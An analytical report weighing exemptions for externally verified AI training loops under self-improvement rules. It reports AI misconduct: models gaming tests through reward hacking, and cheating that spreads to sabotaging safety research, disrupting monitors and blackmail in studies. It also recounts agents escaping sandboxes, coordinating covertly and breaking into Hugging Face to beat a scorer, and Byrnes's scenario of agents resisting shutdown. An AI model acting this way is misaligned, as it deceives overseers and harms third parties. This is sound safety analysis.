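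That is a fair complaint about a badly drafted law, but legislators could fix it without exempting external verifiers. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to frontier companies and their new models, so it would leave out a chess program without anyone inspecting its verifier. Reasoning models are a harder case because frontier companies do train them with RLVR. But the number of these models can't settle whether the rule should cover them, because that is the question in dispute.

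The best argument for an exemption is that inspectors can audit a fixed test. They can read a test suite, run it again on the accepted programs and get the same verdicts. To audit a model judge, they would need the exact model and its instructions. Simonds and colleagues found that a judge could be reliable under one set of instructions and easy to fool under three others. An exemption would also give developers a reason to replace model judges with tests. However, it would give them the same reason to build external measures of progress in AI research, and they already have several such measures.

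### AI research has external verifiers too

The main argument against exempting external verifiers is that the exemption would cover an AI system that tries out changes to another AI system and keeps the ones that score better. Many self-improvement rules are meant to control this kind of work. The score could be the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on, the running time of a training program, or the model's result on a benchmark with an answer key. None of these measurements relies on a model's judgment, so they all count as external verifiers.

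Google already uses AI in this way. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves computer programs. An engineer decides what to improve and how to measure it by supplying a working program, marking the parts that may change, and writing code that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, then stores it in a database from which it draws examples for later prompts.

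Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its own computing systems.

| Part | What the system measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Running time on Google's TPU chips | Routine 23% faster on average, Gemini's training time down 1% |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator, using records of past workloads | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
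| An arithmetic circuit in a future TPU | Area and power, with checks that the circuit still worked | Unnecessary bits removed |
| The attention code of a large transformer model | Running time, with outputs compared against the original code | Core routine 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |

These are the company's own figures, and some are less impressive than they look. Other design tools independently found the same saving in the TPU circuit. The 23% speed-up cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. If the routine now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time, which means it took up only about 5% of the total before the change. Even eliminating it would have saved only that 5%. At 1% per round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle of improving AlphaEvolve takes months.

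The saving in engineers' time may matter more. The paper says optimising the routine took days of automated experiments instead of several months of work by engineers. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' work as weeks rather than months.

AlphaEvolve doesn't train the Gemini models that propose its edits, so it isn't a verified loop in the strict sense. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on its results as a natural next step. If the exemption covered only training, AlphaEvolve would still be subject to the rule. But a company could use RLVR to train a model to do what AlphaEvolve does, with running time as the reward, and that training would be exempt.

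### From 3x to 52x

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that is closer to AI research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

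Here, too, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all worked on the same task, but it still rests on Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic has also given AI agents an open research problem, which was to train a strong model well under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the fraction of a gap that the agents closed:

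$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

The gap was the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

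Not all AI research can be scored this way. Anthropic reports that its models are still much weaker than people at choosing what to work on. To measure this judgment, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, asked models for a better next step, and had another copy of Claude decide whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The model's choice won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An exemption for external verifiers wouldn't cover a loop that trained on those decisions, because the judge would be a model.

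How much the exemption would let through therefore depends on how much of the work can be checked externally. Suppose that work takes up a fraction $c$ of research time, and AI makes it $s$ times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}.$$

If AI makes the checkable work 10 times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast when half of it is checkable and 5.3 times as fast when nine tenths of it is. The labs don't systematically report the figures an outsider would need to estimate $c$, the checkable share. Even a 1.8-fold speedup would be a large acceleration to exempt from a rule meant to limit it.

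### Does crediting the environment rule out AI improving AI?

Supporters of an exemption could reply that in all these cases the improvement came from the measurements, not the AI, so this isn't AI improving AI. Both steps of this argument are weak.

The case for an exemption first assumes that if the environment supplied the improvement, the model didn't. In Anthropic's test, the task and the correctness checks stayed the same while the speed-up rose from about 3x to about 52x. Unless something else about the test changed, such as the time allowed, the difference came from the models. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did worse at finding matrix multiplication methods when they replaced its mix of Gemini models with one small model, or when they stopped showing the models earlier versions of the program. The scoring code was essential, but it didn't determine how good the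 results would be.

The other step assumes that whoever improves something must also be the source of the information about what works. People don't use the word "improve" that way. A human researcher who tries 100 changes to a training program and keeps the three that lower the validation loss has learned from the measurements which three to keep. If that meant the researcher hadn't improved the model, hardly anyone would ever have improved one. A chemist who develops a drug also depends on experiments, and people still say the chemist developed it.

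Crediting the environment does count against the different claim that a model can keep improving without any contact with the world. A loop that depends on experiments can't run faster than the experiments do, so for anyone worried about speed, how long the verifier takes matters more than whether it is external. This limit could be important in medicine, where a trial may take years, but it is much weaker for training against unit tests, which can finish in seconds.

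### The purpose of the rule

Whether an external verifier should earn an exemption depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Straits Times reports that he proposed the waiting period to stop self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says in the CityNews article that AI development gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. If the rule is meant to limit speed, an exemption for external verifiers makes little sense. Automatic checks often let a loop run without waiting for people, so the exemption would tend to favour the fastest loops.

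A rule could instead aim to ensure that people can still understand how AI systems are built. A passing verdict shows that something works, but not why. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs is a few lines of code that people can read, and Google chose it over a neural network partly for that reason. But training a model on thousands of accepted programs changes its parameters, and engineers can't read those changes as they would read code.

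A rule meant to prevent loss of control should depend on what a model can do and what it tends to do. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Unit tests of a program don't show how the model that wrote it will behave on other tasks.

The source of the verdict matters much more when the aim is to stop models from passing mistakes to their successors. If each model judges its successor's training data, a mistake such as a wrong tax rate can survive indefinitely because every judge shares it. Tests written by someone who looked up the rate would catch it. A rule with this aim has good reason to be stricter about self-judged loops.

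Even then, the tests protect only against the mistakes they cover. If developers wrote new tests for each generation of models, and each set had an independent 50% chance of catching a particular fault, the fault would have about a 3% chance of surviving five generations. A fixed set is easy to audit because it doesn't change, but for the same reason, if it missed the fault once, it would miss it every time. Deliberate tampering is even harder to catch. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised an AI research agent inside a lab could subtly influence later systems, and a competent attacker would make sure the altered code passed its tests.

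### An exemption with conditions

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, have published the proposal closest to a middle position. They would limit only the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. They would also encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work and applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They sort activities by risk and propose no exemption for external verifiers.

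A conditional exemption would depend on both the verifier and the type of work. It might cover a loop only if people wrote the verifier, training couldn't change it, the domain was narrow, the tasks included no AI research, and an auditor had checked the accepted answers with tests the loop hadn't used.

Requiring verifiers to be fixed and written by humans would exclude self-judging in which a model learns to give answers that it will vote for itself. If applied strictly, the rule would also exclude AlphaProof, because a model translated most of its training problems into formal statements, although AlphaProof could learn from wrong translations too. Developers also sometimes need to change a test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many human-written tests that rejected correct programs. A sensible version of the rule would let people repair tests between training runs, as long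 as they recorded the changes.

A narrow domain is easy to define for AlphaZero, whose network for a game can play only that game. It is harder to define for a language model, because training on one kind of task can improve the model at another. Absolute Zero trained a model only on programming exercises, and the model's average mathematics score rose by about 15 points. An auditor would therefore have to test what else the model had become better at, and not just read the list of training tasks. Programming itself is hardly narrow in this context, since Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026.

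The ban on AI research tasks would be the hardest condition to define. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer who announced AlphaEvolve's general release to Google Cloud customers, presents designing a microchip, planning a delivery network and optimising the training architecture of a large AI model as similar problems. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method of its kind. This is a mathematical result, but AI systems spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The ban could be defined by the immediate purpose of the work, and would then cover the routine for training Gemini but not the mathematics. The data-centre rule would still be a borderline case, because it frees computing power that Google can use for AI or for anything else.

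Testing on unseen cases guards against results that are due to luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no real effect on validation loss. Because the measurements are noisy, the best will still look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. An auditor could catch this by measuring the chosen change again on new text.

AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini routine would probably meet every condition except the ban on AI research. Engineers defined how to score it, the system couldn't change the mathematical operation, and the domain was very narrow. The engineers optimised the routine for half of the input sizes they had collected and tested it on the other half. For a rule concerned with the speed of AI progress, the ban on AI research therefore provides nearly all the protection. The other conditions mostly ensure that the verdicts are accurate, and accurate verdicts make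 a research loop more effective.

### Five loops compared

The table applies the three positions to five loops. "Covered" means the self-improvement rule applies if the loop is otherwise within its scope, not that the rule forbids the loop.

| Loop | Exemption for any external verifier | No exemption | Conditional exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that learns from proofs checked by Lean | Exempt | Covered | Exempt if people wrote the statements, the prover is specialised and it passes the audit |
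| A coding model trained on programs that pass human-written tests | Exempt | Covered | Usually covered, since programming ability is broad and useful for AI research |
| A coding model trained on programs that pass model-written tests | Exempt if only the running of the tests has to be external | Covered | Covered |
| An agent that changes a model's training code and keeps changes that lower validation loss | Exempt | Covered | Covered, because this is AI research |
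| A model trained on essays that it has graded itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The unconditional exemption is strangest in the last two rows. The agent edits the training code, trains a model with it, measures the validation loss and keeps the edit if the loss is lower. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a similar loop for an image classifier, in which the language model proposes a larger network and a different training algorithm. According to CityNews, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others have spent years trying to get models to train and improve new AI systems. Thickstun says these efforts have produced minor improvements and no big creative leaps, while Aguirre thinks AI companies are now much closer to such leaps. If Aguirre is right, the rule would exempt the loop most likely to accelerate AI development while still restricting a model that practises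 writing essays. That might be reasonable if the rule is meant to prevent inherited mistakes, but it is the opposite of what a rule meant to slow AI development should do.

Model-written tests would also create a loophole if the exemption required only that the tests be run externally. Even the essay loop might qualify, because the model could write a short program that scores essays by their length and number of examples, and the scoring would involve no further judgment by the model. An exemption would therefore have to depend on where the tests came from as well as how they were run.

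The coding model with human-written tests is the hardest case for the middle position. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train such models, and people wrote the tests, so the loop looks like a good candidate for an exemption. But a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at much of the work of AI research, even if none of its training tasks involved AI. Exempting this loop would therefore permit much of the acceleration that Amodei's proposal is meant to slow. Excluding it would give little relief to current reasoning-model training and leave mostly specialised systems exempt, which a rule for frontier models might not have covered anyway.

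## Whether external verifiers make training loops more dangerous

A training loop can make a model more dangerous by making it more capable of harm or more inclined to cause it. These don't always go together. A chess program that beats every human player isn't a threat, and a model with bad aims that can't write working code isn't much of one either. People who worry about external verifiers have both dangers in mind, and evidence for one is often used as evidence for the other.

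The argument that external verifiers make training loops more dangerous has three steps. First, with an external verifier, a judge's understanding no longer limits training, so a model's abilities can grow past what people can assess. Second, the verifier usually scores only results, so training rewards any method that scores well. Third, verifiers have faults, and a model under enough optimization pressure will find them.

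### Ability without a ceiling

Silver and Sutton complained that human raters can't reward a strategy unless they see its merit. For someone worried about safety, that limit is useful, because if a person has to recognise an answer as good before training rewards it, the model mostly gets better at things people can follow.

As problems get harder, a model judge becomes less reliable at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, until its verdicts carry no information about correctness. An exact verifier accepts only correct answers at any difficulty, so the loop stalls only when the generator stops producing correct answers.

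That last condition matters a lot. Yue's group found that small models trained with RLVR rarely solved problems that their starting models couldn't solve with enough attempts. If large language models behave the same way, removing the limit set by the verifier matters less than it seems to. However, AlphaZero started from random play and far surpassed human players. A self-judged loop doesn't have a fixed limit either, because the judge can improve along with the generator, though it didn't improve fast enough in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

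What people are supposed to assess also matters. A mathematician who can't follow a very long machine-written proof can still use Lean to confirm that it is valid, but not to learn why it works. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that researchers at Google DeepMind disagree about effective strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton welcome them, while colleagues of Silver's who developed a training method called MONA treat them as something to avoid. Byrnes thinks both groups have a point, since these strategies are good for capabilities and bad for safety.

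### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, wrote his essay in reply to Silver and Sutton. They had suggested building an agent's reward from measurements of the world, chosen to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would adjust the combination over time.

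Byrnes describes other ways the agent could raise that score. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to lengthen their sleep. A powerful enough agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Byrnes argues that adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could then increase its reward by pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction.

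A flawless reward wouldn't solve the whole problem. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of what is worth doing, and the real reward corrects that estimate only afterwards. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because of what they have learned to value, even though taking it would activate the brain's reward system. The delay is harmless for most plans, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already rewritten its reward function or copied itself somewhere out of reach.

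Developers get good results from reinforcement learning anyway because they can train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, then fail suddenly once agents plan well enough to treat their developers' corrections as another obstacle.

Byrnes's argument concerns future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He exempts today's language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from human text. His argument also isn't a general case for model judges, because he thinks an agent would game human feedback too, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he argues that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems is unlikely to help with such agents. One of his reasons does favour judges, however. He blames part of the problem on reward functions being code instead of natural language, and a model judge can at least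 be told to reject programs that interfere with their tests.

In a comment under the first essay, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would soon correct the lying and cheating of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that he was too optimistic about language models, but it doesn't show whether he is right about the agents he was mainly writing about.

### Why hard problems reward cheating

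*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's Law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when strongly optimised. In a training loop with an external verifier, the problem should be worst on tasks the model can't solve legitimately.

Suppose that on each attempt the generator solves a problem honestly with probability $p$ and gets past the verifier by cheating with probability $h$. If the verifier accepts both, the share of accepted answers that are cheats is

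$$\frac{h}{p+h}.$$

Suppose the generator cheats successfully once in 1,000 attempts. On a problem it solves honestly half the time, only 0.2% of the accepted answers are cheats. That share rises to half on a problem it solves honestly once in 1,000 attempts, and to 100% on an impossible problem.

Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the cheat. GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly, whether the program solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the tests. Developers who want a stronger model usually give it harder problems, which also increases the share of reward earned by cheating.

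This applies mostly to verifiers that check only an answer's effects. A proof checker examines every step of a proof, so it checks the method as well as the result. But it doesn't check how the model got the proof, and the model might have copied it from a file it wasn't supposed to open.

### When cheating spreads

When a model cheats on programming tests, its scores become less reliable and its programs may not work. In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that the harm can extend well beyond these problems.

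Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in real coding environments used to develop Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at that point its scores rose sharply on every test of misalignment (behaviour its developers didn't intend and wouldn't want). CyberScoop quotes the researchers' list of such behaviours, which includes sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitors, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

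Nobody had trained the model to do any of those things. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

Anthropic tried several remedies. Training on human preferences worked only in part. The model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming, which would be easy to miss. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating during training made matters worse. The best remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it showed far less of the wider misbehaviour. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being deceptive or harmful. Anthropic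 says it uses this method when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that the company fails to notice.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems, deliberately making the tests wrong so that an honest program would fail, and hinted to the model how it could cheat. In the notation above, $p$ was about zero. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

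Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, and by the end of training those models cheated nearly every time. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise, and misalignment was also lower in models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. Models given inoculation prompts still cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat. Another group, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested, so the method may not always work.

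Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in training environments. Afterwards the model's answers described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, the opposite of what a developer relying on those answers would have expected. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

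All of this evidence is about models' aims, and it points to a problem with faulty verifiers more than with external ones, since an external test need not have loopholes. The experiments also pushed the models hard towards cheating, with hints and, in the replication, with problems that they couldn't solve honestly. They don't show how far misbehaviour would spread in a loop where, for example, one accepted program in 500 was a cheat.

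### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. During the tests, AI agents left their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an evaluation rather than training, so the external verifier's verdicts didn't change any model, but the agents were still trying to beat it.

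Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

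METR concluded that the agents attacked a company mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found them and wanted to get round that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is roughly what we would expect if agents cheat mainly when honest work earns no reward.

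In its own review, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model involved. In one case an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI thinks rewards like this may have contributed to the behaviour in July. METR didn't examine training, so the claim rests on OpenAI's account.

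The break-in is strong evidence of the agents' ability. METR judged that, by pooling their work, they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. The break-in is less clear evidence about their aims. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and many joined anyway, though others refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

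The models' tendency to attack infrastructure also depended on the setting. It could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI later ran the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The attacks therefore look more like an extreme effort to satisfy a scorer than like the broadly malicious behavior that Anthropic's tests found, though the distinction made little difference to Hugging Face.

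### What can go wrong with a model judge

Replacing the external verifier with a model judge introduces other problems, including favouritism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise text they had written, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly when grading. In a simple self-judged loop, every candidate answer is the model's own, so it cannot favour its answers over another model's. It may instead favour its most typical answers, which would reinforce its habits. The bias would matter more if a company used a model to choose between training data from the model's own family and data from other sources.

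A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it is well argued. OpenAI's technical report lists persuading a model judge among the common forms of reward hacking, and Simonds and colleagues saw a model learn to do this. A program that passes only because of a gap in the tests often looks odd to anyone who reads it, whereas an answer that fooled a judge might fool a person too. A self-judged loop could therefore make a model worse at its task but better at seeming right.

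Models can also inherit traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy acquired the trait. Misalignment spread in the same way, and code also transmitted traits. The effect didn't appear when the two models came from different base models. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, Tan and colleagues showed that inoculation prompting can prevent this transmission.

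An external verifier doesn't obviously prevent models from inheriting traits through training data, though people sometimes count this as a reason to distrust self-judged loops in particular. The generator still writes every accepted program, and unit tests select for correct output, not for the absence of hidden traits. Even if each round restarts from the original model, the latest model's programs could pass on a bad trait. A model judge could make this worse by preferring answers from a model like itself. Taking the data from a different family of models, or from people, would be a more reliable protection.

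### Faults that people can find and fix

The best argument that external verifiers are safer is that people can repair them. When developers discover that programs can pass a test without doing the task, they can fix the test and rerun it on every program accepted so far to identify the bad training data. Changing a model judge's instructions is less predictable, because its verdicts on unrelated answers may change too. Auditors found the flawed human-written tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could examine each test individually.

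Fixing loopholes in verifiers seems to work, within limits. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, closing the loopholes prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour.

The weakness is in the word "observed", because developers find some kinds of loophole less often than others. Suppose an environment has 90 obvious loopholes and 10 subtle ones, and developers find and fix 95% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. On average, 4.5 obvious and 8 subtle loopholes remain. The environment has far fewer loopholes than before, but nearly two thirds of those left are the kind developers tend to miss. Byrnes similarly expects developers to respond to warning signs in general by training away the bad behaviour they can see, congratulating themselves and carrying on.

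OpenAI also admits that it can't easily guarantee that every task has an honest solution, because its training runs are large and their infrastructure sometimes fails. Since the incident it has been expanding its use of graders that check how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely when necessary.

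That second change deals directly with impossible problems. If an agent facing one reports it correctly with probability $e$ and earns the reward for doing so, the share of rewarded attempts that are cheats falls from 100% to

$$\frac{h}{e+h}.$$

With $h$ still at one in 1,000 and $e$ at 10%, that is about 1%. But the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, or agents will learn to give up on the hard ones. Deciding whether an agent behaved acceptably also takes judgment, so this remedy may bring a model judge back into a loop whose results an external verifier checks.

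### The two loops compared

The table compares loops that use only one kind of verifier.

| | External verifier | Model judge or majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | What the generator can ever get right | What the judge can tell apart, which may rise as the model improves |
| Drift | The verifier stays the same unless someone changes it, but the model's aims can still change | The standard can change with the model, as in the majority-vote run that collapsed |
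| Exploitability | Gaps in tests, faults in simulators and access to hidden answers; very little for a proof checker | Persuasive wording and errors that the model and judge share |
| Auditability | Anyone with the tests can rerun them, though a physical experiment is harder to repeat | An auditor needs the exact model and instructions, and verdicts may vary between runs |
| Speed | Seconds for many unit tests, years for some medical trials | As long as a model takes to read the answer, often several times |

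If danger is measured by a model's ability, external verifiers are more dangerous than model judgment because they improve models more. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, every model gained more from a round of training with exact answers than from a round of judging itself. Shafayat and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse, but a model that has collapsed is hardly dangerous.

The evidence doesn't show which kind of loop does more harm to a model's aims. The studies in which cheating spread to other misbehaviour used programming environments, and no comparable experiment has trained one copy of a model to beat faulty tests and another to fool a judge, then compared their misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny's problems would suit such an experiment, with a persuadable model judge replacing the tests for the second copy.

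The most worrying verifier may be one that is accurate on nearly every task but faulty on a few. Training on the tasks it grades correctly would keep making the model more capable, while training on the others would teach it to cheat. Developers would see scores rising and have little reason to look for the fault. With a poor judge, the model is more likely to stop improving before it can do much harm.
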